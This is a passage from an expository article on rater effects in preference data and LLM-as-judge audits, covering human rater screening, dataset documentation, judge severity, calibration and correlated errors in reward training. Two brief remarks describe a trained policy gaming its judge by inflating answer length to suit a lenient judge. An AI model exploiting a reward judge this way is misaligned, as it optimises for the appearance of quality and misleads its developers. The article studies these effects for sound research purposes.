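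Rater effects may be a bigger problem for AI developers than for testing companies. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found large rater effects were uncommon in testing companies' big pools of trained, long-serving raters. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects. When a pool is small, a few unusual raters can affect a large share of the labels.

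### Reward-model builders from 2017 to 2023

The first well-known system of this kind allowed for careless raters. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the researchers dropped the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

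Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} + 0.05$$

This formula is equivalent to Aczel and colleagues' later model with every rater's reliability set to 0.9. It reduces the loss from rater mistakes. If a contractor picks the worse clip when the true gap is six logits, the loss is 3.0 instead of the standard 6.0. Most later reward models dropped this allowance for error.

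The 2017 system also chose pairs adaptively. It trained several reward models and had raters compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. The researchers reported that this sometimes led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random.

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built the summarization system whose ratings Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish later reanalyzed. Their controls on raters resembled an examination board's. New raters were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, some of which were followed immediately by an explanation of the researchers' own choice. The company kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, and the researchers talked with raters about disagreements.

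OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Rater agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Where three raters judged the same pair, taking the majority choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each label independently had a 72% chance of matching, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The smaller gain makes sense because some pairs were close, and more votes on a close pair don't make the researcher's choice more predictable. OpenAI still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs.

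Long Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates took a screening test in which they ranked answers, flagged sensitive content and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the ranking and flagging. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers per prompt, with ties allowed. Because the 36 pairs produced by ranking nine answers are not independent judgments, Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training to reduce overfitting.

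The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures provide no evidence that screening raised agreement, but they don't show that it was useless, because the two groups may have judged different material. Screening by agreement can also turn away careful candidates who want something else from a chatbot.

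Agreement rates are hard to compare across projects because they depend on how close in quality the paired answers are. If every rater has an 84% chance of picking the better answer in every pair, two raters agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. If the chance is 76%, they agree about 63% of the time, roughly the rate Anthropic reported between its researchers and crowdworkers in 2022. Anthropic's raters could have been less careful than OpenAI's, or the answers they compared could have been closer in quality.

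For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta required raters to choose one of two answers and grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice in 81% of pairs graded "significantly better" but only 55% of those graded "negligibly better/unsure". The grades therefore helped identify which choices were predictable, whether or not they were useful in the training loss.

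Meta also tested candidates in several stages. On one test of 31 questions, candidates had to match the company's preferences more than 26 times. A candidate who matches 90% of the time in the long run has an 81% chance of passing, and one who matches 80% of the time has a 23% chance. A longer test would separate the two better. Since OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of ordinary pairs, a pass mark this high makes sense only if the questions are fairly clear-cut. Passing then shows that a rater understands the guidelines, but not how they will judge pairs that are close in quality.

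### What public datasets record

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that collecting preference data is still the least transparent part of post-training. He considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of open human preference data with a published method. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA added a fourth and sometimes a fifth rater only when the first three disagreed strongly, much as examination boards bring in a third marker. NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgments, which inflates agreement by removing evidence of disagreement, much as adaptive pairing inflates the SSR.

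The table compares HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 with four other public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 2023 release of Arena votes, and the Allen Institute for AI's MultiPref. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair.

| Dataset | Rater identity | Judgments per pair | Planned repeats by the same rater | Order shown | Ties | Strength of preference |
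|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Coded | Usually 1 | None documented | Not stated | No | Nine-point scale |
| Anthropic (2022) | No | 1 | None documented | No | No | Collected but not released |
| Arena votes (2023) | Coded | 1 | None documented | Yes | Yes | No |
| MultiPref (2024) | Coded | 4 | None documented | Answers labeled A and B | Yes | Two levels |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | No | 3 to 5 | None documented | Answers numbered | No option for raters | Three levels |
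| HelpSteer3 (2025) | No | Up to 3 released | None documented | Answers numbered | "About the same" label | Three levels |

MultiPref is the most useful of the six datasets for studying differences between raters, because several identifiable people judged each pair. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, researchers can see that raters disagreed about a pair, but not whether the same rater is always the one who disagrees. None of the six includes planned repeat judgments by the same rater, so researchers can't separate lasting differences between raters from inconsistency within individual raters. Researchers also can't use labels such as A and B to study order effects unless the documentation confirms that the labels match the positions on the screen.

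The largest closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish no comparable records for the human preference data behind their current models. Recent reports from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai describe training methods in detail but reveal little about individual raters. Contracts with data vendors often restrict what a developer can release. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT's raters in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. He points out that even when companies publish a specification of how their models should behave, outsiders can't check whether the raters' labels or the finished model follow it.

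Private practice may be much better than it appears from the public data. OpenAI was already using a shared pool and checking individual raters in 2020, but a file of chosen and rejected answers would not show this. A company with millions of users can also compare answers on real requests, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. The gaps in the table are therefore stronger evidence about what outside researchers can study than about what laboratories know.

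### A budget of 10,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can pay 20 raters to make 500 comparisons each, or 10,000 in total. With one judgment per pair, this covers 10,000 pairs. The developer could instead set aside 5% of the judgments for repeats by the same rater and 10% for pairs that several raters judge.

Each rater would then judge 425 pairs that nobody else sees and 50 shared pairs, and would judge 25 of the shared pairs a second time. If four randomly chosen raters judge each shared pair, there are 250 shared pairs. The developer gets judgments on 8,750 different pairs, 1,250 (12.5%) fewer than if every judgment covered a different pair.

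Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, losing 12.5% of the pairs lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points. Having three raters judge every pair would leave 3,333 pairs and lower it by about 1.7 points, before counting any benefit from cleaner labels.

The table shows what the 1,500 repeated and shared judgments can measure, assuming raters contradict themselves 20% of the time and two raters disagree 27% of the time.

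| Quantity | Data | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| How often raters contradict themselves | 500 repeats | 1.8 points |
| How often one rater contradicts themselves | 25 repeats | 8 points |
| How often two raters disagree | 250 shared pairs | 1.7 points |
| How often one rater agrees with the others | 50 shared pairs | 5 points |
| Lasting disagreement, τ | Repeats and shared pairs | 0.05 |

In this example, τ is 2 × (0.27 − 0.20) = 0.14, so most of the disagreement comes from individual raters changing their answers. Taking the repeats from the shared pairs matters because both rates then describe the same material. If the repeats were easier, raters would look more consistent than they are and τ would be too high.

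The figures for individual raters are much less precise. A developer could spot someone who contradicts themselves half the time, but couldn't reliably rank 20 raters who are all fairly good. The shared pairs can also show whether there are two groups of raters who keep disagreeing with each other.

The developer could schedule half the repeats within a day and the other half two weeks later. The difference between the two contradiction rates would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change in raters' standards or a tendency to remember earlier choices. If the project also collects ratings, the shared answers can link the raters for a Rasch model.

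Developers who collect human comparisons should adopt a plan like this and publish the coded rater IDs, repeats and presentation order with the data. They should also choose at least some pairs at random and calculate reliability from those, because there is strong evidence that adaptive pairing can inflate it. The plan reduces the number of new pairs by about an eighth, a modest loss for buyers who often throw out much of their first batches anyway. Examination boards have long used seeds and double marking to find erratic raters. It is much less certain that the same controls produce better reward models, because the published projects changed their screening, training and data together and never tested the controls separately.

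## Language models as raters (2023 to 2026)

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers have since used language models as judges in training, where they often score one answer at a time against a rubric. Unlike a comparison, such a score depends on how severe the rater is. Researchers have therefore recently audited LLM judges for faults that psychologists found in human examiners.

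### Twelve judges mark the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's 1,000-point scale. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English school essays. Each model marked each of its essays three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data.

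On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The gap between the two was 219 points (95% confidence interval 212 to 226). Every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change its correlation, so a developer who chooses judges by correlation can't detect this difference in severity.

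On the English essays, two trained human examiners' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the 11 judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. The gap between the highest and lowest of 11 judges will naturally be larger than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the examiners', although two examiners give only a rough idea of how much people vary.

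A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, about 94% of pairs of judges kept the same order of severity in Portuguese, but only 78% did in English. Severity can vary across essays too. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which narrows the spread of scores. One set showed no such pattern, and another showed the reverse.

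Averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate. One or two calls were enough for a reliability of 0.80. The standard deviation of a judge's marks for the same essay was about 43 points on average, and averaging three calls reduces it to 25. Averaging more calls will not correct Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to mark 189 points too low. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from a human examiner's marks than a second human examiner was.

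Severity can also hide which judge is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3 70B. Without their average offsets, the errors would be about 153 and 181, so Claude, the harshest judge, would be more accurate than Llama.

### Two null results

Sunkavalli expected judges' severity to distort rankings of the judges by their agreement with human marks. Correcting for severity swapped some adjacent judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could have missed smaller effects. It ranked only judges, so it doesn't show whether severity distorts rankings of answers or language models.

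At first, language-model judges seemed to show more halo than trained people, meaning that their scores for separate qualities were more entangled, but the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When Sunkavalli compared their scores for the same qualities on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human examiners. The estimates for the people also changed greatly depending on whether the statistical model included the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

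Asking for each quality in a separate call roughly halved halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges, but it multiplies the number of calls by the number of qualities.

### Calibration and version changes

Sunkavalli also tested remedies outside the preregistered plan. The simplest is to have people score some anchor essays, find the judge's average difference from the human scores, and subtract it from all of the judge's scores. Ten anchors lowered the typical error from 191 points to 167, and 100 lowered it to 160. Also matching the spread of the human scores lowered it to 154. A more flexible method that matched percentiles did worse, at 178, because 100 essays were too few to fit it.

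Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better. Calibration matters more when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. With 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which reduced the share of essays it misclassified from 57% to 26%.

Calibration also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity by more than chance would. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five, contrary to the preregistered prediction that only severity would change.

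A developer can detect large shifts by scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the judge and testing whether the average difference is zero. This test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Developers should save the old version's scores in advance, because the provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's judges during the study.

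### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale built from human judgments of hateful social-media comments. The judgments came from more than 11,000 people, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insulted a group or called for violence. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a severe rater in this study is less likely to call a comment hateful.

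All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Llama 3.3 70B was 1.09 logits less severe than GPT-5.4, so its odds of choosing a more hateful category over the one below were about three times as high. In a group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity.

The models also skipped response categories on the most serious questions, which asked about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Each step up a scale should require a more hateful comment than the last. Suppose a question has three categories, "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", with thresholds of −1 and 1. A comment midway between the thresholds gets "neutral" 58% of the time. If the thresholds are reversed, to 1 and −1, the same comment gets "neutral" only 16% of the time, and "neutral" is never the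 most likely answer for any comment.

Measuring agreement did not expose the problem, because judges who all skip the same category still agree. The models' chance-corrected agreement on the violence question was 0.76. The questions may be partly at fault. The scale's creators had already merged the categories for these three questions into two so that the questions would work better for human raters. A five-point rubric that works like a yes-or-no question will produce many ties between answers.

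Reversing the order of the ten questions made most models less likely to flag comments. The effect was significant for the four least capable models, and for GPT-OSS 120B it cut the odds of choosing a higher category by almost half. Severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, with significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted. A judge whose severity varies with content in this way might apply different standards to different prompts, even if it applies the same standard to all the answers to one prompt.

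### What remains hard to judge

Even with severity removed, some judgments are harder than others. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings from eight people and 17 LLM judges. Both groups rated 1,600 machine-written news summaries, which are closer to chatbot answers than student essays are.

They then measured how far the ratings fell from the model's predictions. If the model predicts a rating of 4.2 from each of three equally severe raters, and they give 5, 4 and 2, the average distance is about 1.1. A large distance means that raters found the summary hard to judge for reasons other than its quality, the criterion or their severity.

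Quality ratings from people and models were moderately correlated (0.37), but the difficulty of a judgment for people was barely correlated with its difficulty for models (0.15). However, eight ratings give a noisy measure of difficulty, and noise lowers a correlation even when the same cases are hard for both groups. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

The judges had difficulty more often than people did when checking whether a summary was consistent with its article (75% of cases versus 51%), but less often when judging whether a summary was coherent (35% versus 57%). Cong and colleagues suggest having people or stronger judges rate the cases that only the original judges find hard. However, simple features, such as length and digit count, predicted these cases only slightly better than chance.

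### When severity reaches the policy

The two large audits scored student essays and social-media comments, not the data that reward models learn from. Whether a judge's severity matters in training depends first on how the developer uses the scores. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt, GRPO's centering removes any constant offset in those scores, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves. If the developer also divides by the group's standard deviation, doubling the spread of the judge's scores has no effect either. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed this on fixed groups of answers.

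Offsets no longer cancel when the reward depends on a pass mark. Suppose four answers deserve 560, 620, 680 and 740 points, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it scores at least 600 and 0 otherwise. The table uses offsets of the sizes Sunkavalli measured.

| Judge's offset | Scores | Centered scores | Rewards with a pass mark of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560, 620, 680, 740 | −90, −30, 30, 90 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
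| −133 | 427, 487, 547, 607 | −90, −30, 30, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| −189 | 371, 431, 491, 551 | −90, −30, 30, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The harshest judge fails every answer, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. But the centered scores are the same for all three judges.

Mixing judges within a group is worse. If Llama 3.3 70B scores the first two answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the last two, the scores become 590, 650, 491 and 551. The last two answers are the best, but they now fall below the average, so training makes them less likely. Assigning judges at random turns this error into noise, which eventually averages out. But if long answers always go to one judge, the policy can learn to write answers of whatever length goes to the more lenient judge.

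If both judges score every answer, a plain average solves the problem because each answer gets the same combined offset. Weighting the judges by their confidence in each answer brings the problem back. Suppose a lenient judge gives two answers 4 out of 5 and a severe judge gives both 3. If the lenient judge has twice the weight on the first answer and the severe judge has twice the weight on the second, the answers get 3.67 and 3.33. Subtracting each judge's usual rating beforehand would prevent this.

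Replacing a judge between training steps does no harm if the developer centers each prompt's scores separately. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), a paper on training a model to attack other models, also describes subtracting a running average of all earlier rewards. If that average moves 1% of the way toward the new rewards at each step, a 133-point drop in rewards still leaves the average off by 49 points after 100 steps. PPO's value function also needs time to adjust. A developer who compares scores from before and after the switch will think the policy has suddenly become worse.

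### Do different judges train different policies?

When scores are centered, judges can differ greatly in severity and still train equally good policies. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges with the same rubrics and four-billion-parameter starting model, standardizing scores within each prompt. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained policies scored 0.296 to 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. On a set of difficult science questions, they scored 0.345 to 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1, as a judge, trained one of the best medical policies but the worst science policy.

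Unless these differences came from chance variation between training runs, the judges must have ranked or spaced the answers differently, because a constant offset or uniform stretch in their scores could not explain them. Answer length was one cause. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before.

Chance may also have played a large part in the medical results, because their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions rather than repeated training. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues ignored answers on which two judges strongly disagreed. Ignoring 5% of the answers gave a score of 0.330, but ignoring 2% gave 0.273, which was worse than ignoring none. These differences suggest that scores vary a lot from one training run to the next.

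Their best method combined this filter with confidence weights and scored 0.364 on HealthBench, higher than any judge alone. Its advantage on the science questions was not significant across five runs. The filter uses raw ratings, so it would discard every answer if one judge were always 1.5 points harsher than the other on the five-point scale. It could also discard the cases in which one judge detects a danger that the other misses.

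Other studies found smaller effects. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with each of three judges produced policies of comparable quality, although one judge favored longer answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), the number of perfect answers on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 as scored by the judge used in training, but only from 25 to 26 as scored by another judge. The second judge scored newly written answers, so chance could account for part of the difference. Developers should still test a policy with a judge that was not used to train it.

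In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The verdicts, which record only whether an answer meets a criterion, produced more ties between answers in all eight settings. Training on the ratings produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, although many differences were small. Yet that judge's ratings agreed with reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. The ratings' finer distinctions may therefore have helped training more than the verdicts' greater accuracy did.

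Zhang and colleagues also had judges assess all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. This made the smaller judge more lenient, and the resulting policies did better in only 6 of the 16 comparisons. The format of a judge's instructions can therefore change its severity even if the model stays the same.

### Errors that judges share

The many-facet Rasch model and Crowd-BT both treat raters' errors as independent, but language models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

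$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on data for testing and training reward models. Across 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, ten judges built from five open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The table shows results for several panels on the same 400 pairs.

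| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate panel had the most strongly correlated errors, even though its judges came from three companies. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors less correlated, but its majority verdict was no more accurate than that of the best three judges.

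Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain some of the correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 5% of pairs, the judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the result for the open-weight judges, but those judges make many more mistakes of their own.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss on a different task with 100 human labels per item. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and to about 2.0 on RewardBench. The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel, or more so. Methods that estimate each judge's reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Methods that learn only from agreement among the judges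 can treat an error that most of them share as correct.

Choosing judges from different model families sometimes helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product data and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from one company and those from several.

Judges can also share a tendency to mark severely. All 11 of Sunkavalli's judges marked the English essays lower than the human examiners did, on all four sets. A Rasch model fitted only to the judges' scores would typically set their average severity to zero, so detecting this shared tendency requires human scores.

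Errors that judges share can also affect the policy. Hossain and colleagues kept only the preference pairs on which judges agreed and trained small models on them with DPO. Once 20% of the data contained shared errors, the policy separated good answers from bad ones less clearly on new pairs, though its accuracy did not change by more than chance would explain.

### Using LLM judges in training

Developers should have one judge, or the same panel, score all the answers to a prompt, center the scores within that prompt and keep the judge's version fixed during a run. This costs almost nothing and removes a judge's constant severity without estimating it. Anyone who uses a pass mark or mixes judges also needs anchor answers with human scores. At 50 cents per human score, 100 anchors cost $50. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, so if the anchors are of similar length, having a judge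 score them three times would cost little more than a dollar. Developers should score the anchors again after any change to the judge or its instructions, and keep some human scores to check for errors that all the judges share.

There is strong evidence that LLM judges differ in severity, and we can work out algebraically when a constant difference cancels. Whether calibration improves training is much less certain. None of these studies measured judges' severity on reward data and then compared a policy trained on calibrated scores with one trained on uncalibrated scores.
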